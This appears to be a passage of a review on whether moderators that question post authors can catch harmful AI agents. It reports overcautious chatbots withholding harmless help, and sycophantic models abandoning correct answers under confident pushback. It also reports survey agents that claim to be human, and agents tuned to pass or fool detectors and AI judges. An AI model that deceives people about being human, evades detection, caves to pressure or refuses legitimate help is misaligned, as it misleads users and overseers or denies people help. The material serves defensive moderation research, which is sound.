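
Gupta and Tanwisuth counted every reply to a harmful request other than a refusal as a miss. A model that asked what the request was for therefore scored a miss, even though it hadn't provided what was requested. A reply that declined and then asked a question also counted as a question rather than a refusal. A model that asked more questions about harmful requests would therefore get a lower d′ whatever it would have done next, so the lower d′ doesn't show that clarifying questions make a model worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

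The study also collected only one model reply to each request, so no user answered a question and the models had no new evidence to use. The result is what one would expect from a questioning detector that stopped after asking its first question. It gives no reason to think that asking alone improves judgement, and it does not show what an answer would add.

When the model was instructed to clarify, about 15 more replies in every hundred asked for information, and the user had to respond before getting help. The published totals combine harmful and harmless requests, so they don't show how many of the extra questions went to honest users. They also depend on an automated judge. A human rater agreed with it on only 72 of 105 replies, though most disagreements concerned a different category.

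The main finding about c is probably more reliable than any ranking of the models. The researchers tested ten open models on 850 requests each, but because of cost they tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30. When they repeated the analysis on the same 28 requests for all 13 models, the prompts again affected c more than d′.

### When honest users explain themselves

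Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, studied what happens after a user explains the reason for a request. They took 398 requests that look harmful and paired each with a harmless purpose that people had checked. In one example, someone asks how to imitate a celebrity's social media account because she is taking a marketing course. A language model played the users in 5,970 conversations with 14 chatbots. In some conversations the user explained the purpose at least once, and in others only rephrased the request, complained or made neutral remarks.

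For each request, the researchers measured usefulness with a checklist of about 18 pieces of harmless information. A chatbot's score is the percentage of the list it provided. They also rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as harmful. The table shows five of the 14 chatbots.

| Chatbot | Usefulness of first reply (%) | Purpose stated at the start (%) | Purpose explained later (%) | Purpose never explained (%) |
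|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 49.6 |

The first column shows how much help an honest user loses when a chatbot judges only the request. Explaining the purpose recovers much of that help. Each additional explanation was associated with a checklist score about 10 percentage points higher, after controlling for the quality of the first reply and the length of the conversation. Chatbots that had given the user nothing at first often became useful too. A clarifying question could therefore give honest users a chance to correct a mistaken suspicion.

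Zheng and colleagues conclude that an explanation spread over a conversation can be more effective than one given at the start. But the comparison is uneven, because the scores for the spread-out explanations count everything the chatbot said over an average of four replies, while the scores for a purpose stated at the start come from one reply. For an honest user, stating the purpose immediately may be more practical, since it achieves nearly the same result in a quarter of the exchanges. This supports the milder proposal of asking people for their purpose when they post, before anything has raised suspicion.

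The explanations also made harmful replies more common. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9 per cent after the first turn to 12.2 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4.3 to 22.4 per cent for GPT-5.4, and from 9.4 to 65.0 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B. These users were all designed to be harmless, but anyone who gave the same explanation could have got the same replies.

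Longer conversations would have produced some of this increase anyway, because the measure takes the worst of several replies. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the average harm rating of the worst reply was 1.5 at the start, 3.3 in conversations without an explanation and 3.9 in conversations with one, so about three-quarters of the rise occurred without an explanation. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the ratings were 1.5, 1.7 and 2.1. This rise was much smaller, and most of it occurred only when the user gave an explanation.

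No user in the benchmark lied, so it measures how willing chatbots are to accept an explanation, not how well they tell true explanations from false ones. A chatbot that believed everyone would look very helpful. An operator who wanted to use explanations in moderation would need to test the same system on users who give a plausible but false explanation to hide a harmful purpose.

Replies were 16.4 percentage points more useful than the chatbot's average when the user gave only the reason for asking, and 14.9 points more useful when the user asked again with the reason included. Giving only the reason also increased harm less than half as much as asking again did. A moderator should therefore probably ask the author to describe the post's purpose, without also inviting a new version of the post.

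Users who complained that the chatbot was being too cautious got replies 7.1 points less useful than average, with no reduction in harm. For users who said only something like "I see", replies were 16.1 points less useful than average. Zheng and colleagues suggest that chatbots become more cautious when users disengage, but even a chatbot that isn't suspicious has little reason to provide more information after a neutral remark. The result for complaints is more worrying, because these users were innocent and had been misunderstood.

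Human annotators judged 82 per cent of the simulated messages natural, but the simulated users always continued to the end of the planned conversation and explained themselves without being asked. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how many people would refuse to explain themselves or give up. On the cooking forum, a member who replies that her post breaks no rule and that she resents the question gives the moderator almost nothing to judge the post by, even if she is telling the truth.

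## Evidence on whether evaders can pass the questioning

An evader who knows that a moderator asks questions can prepare for them. Al-Lawati and colleagues ran a small test of this on Bot-Mod. It is apparently the only such test of a detector that questions post authors. More evidence comes from online surveys, where researchers use questions to screen out AI agents, and from experiments in which a simulated user argues with a language model about its answer.

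### Agents told to act harmless

The harmful agents in Bot-Mod's main tests already had instructions to hide their goals. For the evasion test, Al-Lawati and colleagues added one sentence telling each agent to behave harmlessly if a moderator questioned it. They added it after the agent had written its post or comment, so only the answers could change. The table shows the percentage of harmful agents that three detectors caught with and without that sentence. The LLM judge read the answers to Bot-Mod's own probes.

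| Detector | Familiar communities | Familiar, forewarned | New communities | New, forewarned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-Mod | 67.2 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| LLM judge | 63.9 | 52.6 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| AgentXposed | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.0 |

Bot-Mod's recall rose by 3.4 points in familiar communities and 4.4 in new ones, slightly more than the margins of error of 2.7 and 2.5. The judge's recall fell by 11.3 and 12.8 points, respectively. AgentXposed's recall hardly changed, but it missed more than half of the agents either way.

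Asking questions no longer helped when the agents were forewarned and this judge read their answers. The judge caught about the same share of forewarned agents as Bot-Mod catches without asking questions, but it wrongly flagged 14 and 15 per cent of harmless agents, compared with Bot-Mod's 7 and 12 per cent. An operator who expects evaders to prepare would therefore do better to ask no questions than to rely on this judge.

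Al-Lawati and colleagues attribute the difference to how each detector treats a claim of innocence. An agent that abruptly declares itself harmless doesn't sound like an ordinary participant, so Bot-Mod's moderator model assigns its answer a lower probability under the sincere intent, while the judge accepts the claim as true. This explanation fits the way Bot-Mod scores answers, but the researchers didn't test it separately. Bot-Mod also became slightly worse at naming the type of harm, which suggests that forewarned agents' answers contained less information about their particular goal, even though they looked less sincere.

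The same reasoning could count against innocent authors. A forum member who feels accused may also protest that she has nothing to hide, and the moderator model may treat her protest as unlike an ordinary answer. The researchers gave the extra sentence only to harmful agents, so the test doesn't show how often Bot-Mod would flag a harmless agent that defended itself the same way.

The test was also very easy for the moderator. Every agent received the same sentence, and all were small models. They didn't know the questions or the scoring method, and they got no verdicts to learn from. Al-Lawati and colleagues call the attack simple and leave stronger, intentionally misaligned agents to future work. A more capable evader would probably answer as a sincere participant does, without declaring its innocence. The closer the imitation, the less the moderator can learn from any number of questions.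 Bot-Mod's recall rose slightly, so this one clumsy preparation backfired, but that isn't evidence that evaders' preparation generally helps the moderator. In experiments with people, planning helped liars slightly.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Companies that recruit people for paid online surveys have a similar problem. Some participants let an AI agent answer for them, so researchers include questions meant to expose it. The researchers want to know whether the respondent is human, while a moderator wants to know the author's purpose, but in both cases an evader has to give answers that pass as an honest person's.

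Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, used OpenAI's o4-mini to build an agent that played a respondent with a given age, education and income and remembered its earlier answers. The agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention-check trials. When asked directly whether it was a human or a language model, it answered that it was human every time, as did seven of nine other models. It also declined 97.7 per cent of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing computer code in an old programming language.

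The attention checks are the least surprising part of this result because, as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out, researchers designed such safeguards for careless or confused people, not for an opponent who adapts. The agent's consistency is more relevant to questioning, because it lets the agent avoid many of the contradictions that a moderator hopes to find. When it played an 88-year-old, it reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports events, because the children would be adults.

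In *Reply to Westwood*, one of several replies to the study, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a survey platform. Companies such as Prolific compare a participant's behaviour across surveys and check the device, so an agent would need a credible history as well as good answers. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, which prevents others from checking the result. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. Their point about accounts is still sound, and it applies to forums too. Bot-Mod's tests included no account history that could support or contradict the answers.

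### Detection with and without knowledge of the tests

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured how well questions and other checks detect such agents. They put 12 tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, so they knew these respondents were human. They then kept the five tests that few people but many commercial AI agents failed. The table shows how often respondents failed at least one of the five.

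| Respondent | Caught (%) |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4 |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100 |
| Commercial agents with detailed instructions | 100 |
| The same agents with a person's help | 67 to 100 |
| Six agents whose designers didn't know the tests | 100 |
| One agent whose designer knew the tests | 0 |

The first two rows make the tests look better than they are, because Zhang and colleagues chose the five tests for their results on those groups. They did not use the agents with detailed instructions or the six from independent experts to make that choice, so the results on those agents are better evidence. The detailed instructions extended Westwood's, so these tests caught an improved variant of the agent that had passed almost everything a year earlier.

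The last row covers only four of the five tests because the designer skipped one to avoid breaking a browser's terms of use. The designer could run the survey repeatedly and revise the agent after each attempt, which the other experts could not do. Knowing the tests and practising on them together reduced detection from certain to none, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

That agent cost more to run than it could earn. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and each survey cost $6.23 to complete, while participants earned $1. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes the people who use survey agents as participants trying to earn a few dollars, so the cost would deter them. It protects a forum much less, because a manufacturer may gladly spend six dollars on a recommendation that stays up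 for years, and a fraudster who hopes to empty a bank account would spend far more. The agent will probably also get cheaper to run.

The results are less encouraging for a moderator that reads only text, because the best single test examined how respondents typed. A platform may be able to record typing behavior, but Bot-Mod doesn't use it. A question asking whether the respondent was an AI was not among the five that worked, so asking someone directly whether they are a promoter may work no better.

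### What survey companies and platforms report

Zhang and colleagues ran the tests on seven survey platforms, using CloudResearch to reach respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The failure rate was 6 per cent on Prolific, 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk, and in between on the other five. The Prolific rate was not significantly higher than the 2.4 per cent for people tested in person. Some online failures may also have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers.

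Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific found fewer likely AI responses. The study flagged under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, Prolific's detection tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't examine the tool.

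Neither study can show how many evaders passed. Andrew Gordon, the lead researcher on the Prolific study, thinks most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because the responses were of poor quality. Current chatbots did better than people on nearly all of the study's measures. If Gordon is right, the study flagged mostly bad imitators and would have counted a good one as a careful human respondent. Prolific also recruited participants with high approval ratings, so its low rate of flagged responses may not hold for new accounts.

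Researchers can also mistake odd human behaviour for bots. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested from patterns in response times that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets. After *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* disputed this, they conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that the patterns weren't enough to show it, though they still consider such studies vulnerable. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman describes apparent bots that turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment. A moderator that treats stilted answers as suspicious could make the same mistake with honest members.

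Social media companies have also begun to challenge suspected bots, but mostly not by asking about their posts. Reddit may ask an account that behaves suspiciously to confirm that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails (Shrivastava, *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human*). Accepted proofs include passkeys, face recognition and outside identity services (Jacobs, *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification*). X now requires flagged accounts to complete a test meant to prove that the user is a real person (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026).

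Neither article on Reddit gives a pass rate. Reddit says it removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, but that total covers all its enforcement and doesn't show how many bots pass a check. A human promoter would pass all of these checks honestly. The checks could still support questioning indirectly, because an evader who needs many attempts to learn what works may also need many accounts, which the checks could make harder to get.

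### When the author argues back

Questioning gives an author a chance to argue, and language models often accept arguments they should reject. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured this with eight models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets covering everyday reasoning, logic, medicine and academic subjects. They selected questions on which one model disagreed with another, to get two competing answers, each with its reasoning. The first model was right in about half the cases.

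They then presented the competing answer in several ways. Sometimes a user gave it in reply to the model's answer, and sometimes the model received both answers together and had to choose the better one, as a judge would. The table gives averages over the eight models. The averages in the first row are calculated from the published figures for each model.

| How the model met the competing answer | Correct answers given up (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
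|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31 | 56 |
| User's reply with full reasoning | 45 | 66 |
| Formally worded reply with no reasoning | 16 | 32 |
| Casual, confident assertion with no reasoning | 76 | 93 |

Suppose 80 of a moderator's 100 flags are correct and every flagged author objects with a full argument. At these rates, the moderator would withdraw 36 of the 80 correct flags and 13 of the 20 mistaken ones. If it compared the two cases side by side, it would withdraw 25 correct flags and 11 mistaken ones. If the authors made confident assertions instead, it would withdraw 61 correct flags and 19 mistaken ones, restoring nearly all the innocent authors' posts but also about three-quarters of the guilty authors' posts.

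Neither reply in the last two rows of the table gave a reason, so the gap between them shows how much wording matters. DeepSeek V3 gave up 3 per cent of its correct answers after the formal reply and almost 70 per cent after the confident one. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to the confident reply's casual, assertive style. The formal reply also asked the model to take its own earlier analysis into account, which may have helped it keep its answer. Models also differed widely. When the user gave full reasoning, GPT-4.1 gave up 24 per cent of its correct answers and Llama 3.3 gave up 80 per cent. Only GPT-4o mini gave way more often as a judge than in conversation.

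These rates may not apply to moderation. The models are more than a year old, and the questions had definite answers but were hard enough for models to disagree about. Newer models may change their answers less often, but a moderator still needs to reverse its decision when it has wrongly flagged someone. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures the two kinds of change separately, calling a switch from right to wrong "regressive sycophancy" and a switch from wrong to right "progressive sycophancy".

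Better arguments persuaded the models more often. Kim and Khashabi had another model rate the user's and the model's reasoning in 319 cases. On average, the user's reasoning was slightly better when the user persuaded the model and clearly worse when the user didn't. This is reassuring when the honest side has the better argument, but in moderation a dishonest author can have a language model write a good argument for a false account, and the moderator has no independent way to know that the account is false.

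Kim and Khashabi recommend asking the model to evaluate the disagreement in a new session. Bot-Mod goes further, because it never asks its moderator model whether the author is right, and its scoring sessions contain no earlier verdict for the model to defend or abandon. A new session alone gives weaker protection. The judge in the evasion test also read the questions and answers from outside the conversation, but its recall still fell by 11 to 13 points when the agents claimed to be harmless.

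### What the evader learns

Each exchange gives the moderator an answer to weigh, but the author also learns what the moderator is interested in, and then learns from the decision whether the answers worked. The author would learn even more from a stated reason, and in EvoHarmBench the evader received both a verdict and a reason after every attempt. No experiment has measured how much an evader learns from a series of interrogations. The closest evidence is the survey agent that passed every test it attempted, which suggests that what an evader learns could help it a great deal.

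Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests and keep developing new ones. Bot-Mod varies only the wording of its probes. An evader would need about 12 full interrogations, on average, to see all twelve wordings. But the four wordings of each technique are versions of much the same request, so one interrogation would reveal most of what the evader needed to prepare for. Al-Lawati and colleagues used random wordings throughout and never compared them with fixed ones against an evader who knew the questions, so the benefit of this variation is unknown.

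Evaders would find it harder to prepare if the type of question changed, but new questions may not work. In familiar communities, Bot-Mod had a composite F1 of 0.637 with random probes and 0.638 with questions in the style of AgentXposed. Both scores are much closer to the 0.610 it had without questions than to the 0.736 it had with its usual ones. In new communities, neither alternative was clearly better than asking no questions. An operator would therefore have to test each new type of question on honest and dishonest authors before relying on it.

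The three techniques also differed in usefulness. Leaving out the request for checkable details made no measurable difference in familiar or new communities. Leaving out the question about process lowered the score by 0.044 in familiar communities and 0.031 in new ones, and leaving out the confident claim about the agent's purpose lowered it by 0.053 and 0.035. The operator could drop the request for checkable details and so reveal one fewer technique.

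Asking fewer questions would also limit what evaders learn. When Al-Lawati and colleagues lowered Bot-Mod's stopping level from 98 to 90 per cent, the average number of probes fell from 2.9 to 1.8. F1 for separating harmful from harmless agents and the false-positive rate hardly changed, but Bot-Mod became less accurate at naming the type of harm. A platform that treats all harmful posts alike could therefore drop about a third of the questions with almost no loss in detection.

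### Silence and borrowed answers

None of these experiments tested an author who doesn't reply. Bot-Mod's agents answered every probe, and its formula can't score an empty reply because it divides by the number of tokens in the reply. Zhang and colleagues counted only the runs in which an AI agent finished the survey.

Failure to reply could easily be evidence of innocence, though a platform might hold a post until its author replies because it assumes that silence suggests guilt. A promoter is paid to get the post approved and will probably reply, while an ordinary member may not care enough. In an invented example where 40 per cent of honest members and 10 per cent of promoters ignore the question, silence has a likelihood ratio of one quarter for promoters relative to honest members, which makes it evidence of innocence. The real rates would have to come from human users on a real site.

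An explicit refusal is different from silence, but either can be the normal human response. Westwood's agent refused the difficult tasks because most people would refuse them. Al-Lawati and colleagues don't report how Bot-Mod scores refusals.

People who have a language model write their answers are harder still to assess. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish them from agents that complete a survey alone, and Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss them. The closest result is for commercial agents that worked with a person's help. The tests caught all of one agent's runs, 97 per cent of another's and 67 per cent of the third's, though a problem with the survey's design may have lowered the last two figures.

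Many respondents use language models without meaning to deceive. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34 per cent of participants on Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with such a question, although this doesn't prove that they used a model. If a third of honest authors used one and every evader did, an LLM-written answer would be only three times as common among evaders. It would be about as informative as one good probe, and it would count against anyone who uses a model for help with writing in a second language.

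Answers borrowed from a model may also weaken Bot-Mod's scoring. In Bot-Mod's tests, the model that answered the questions had the hidden goal in its instructions, so the goal could influence its wording. A person who asks a model for help may not tell it the goal, and the answer may then contain no trace of it. Nobody has tested a detector that questions authors on such answers.
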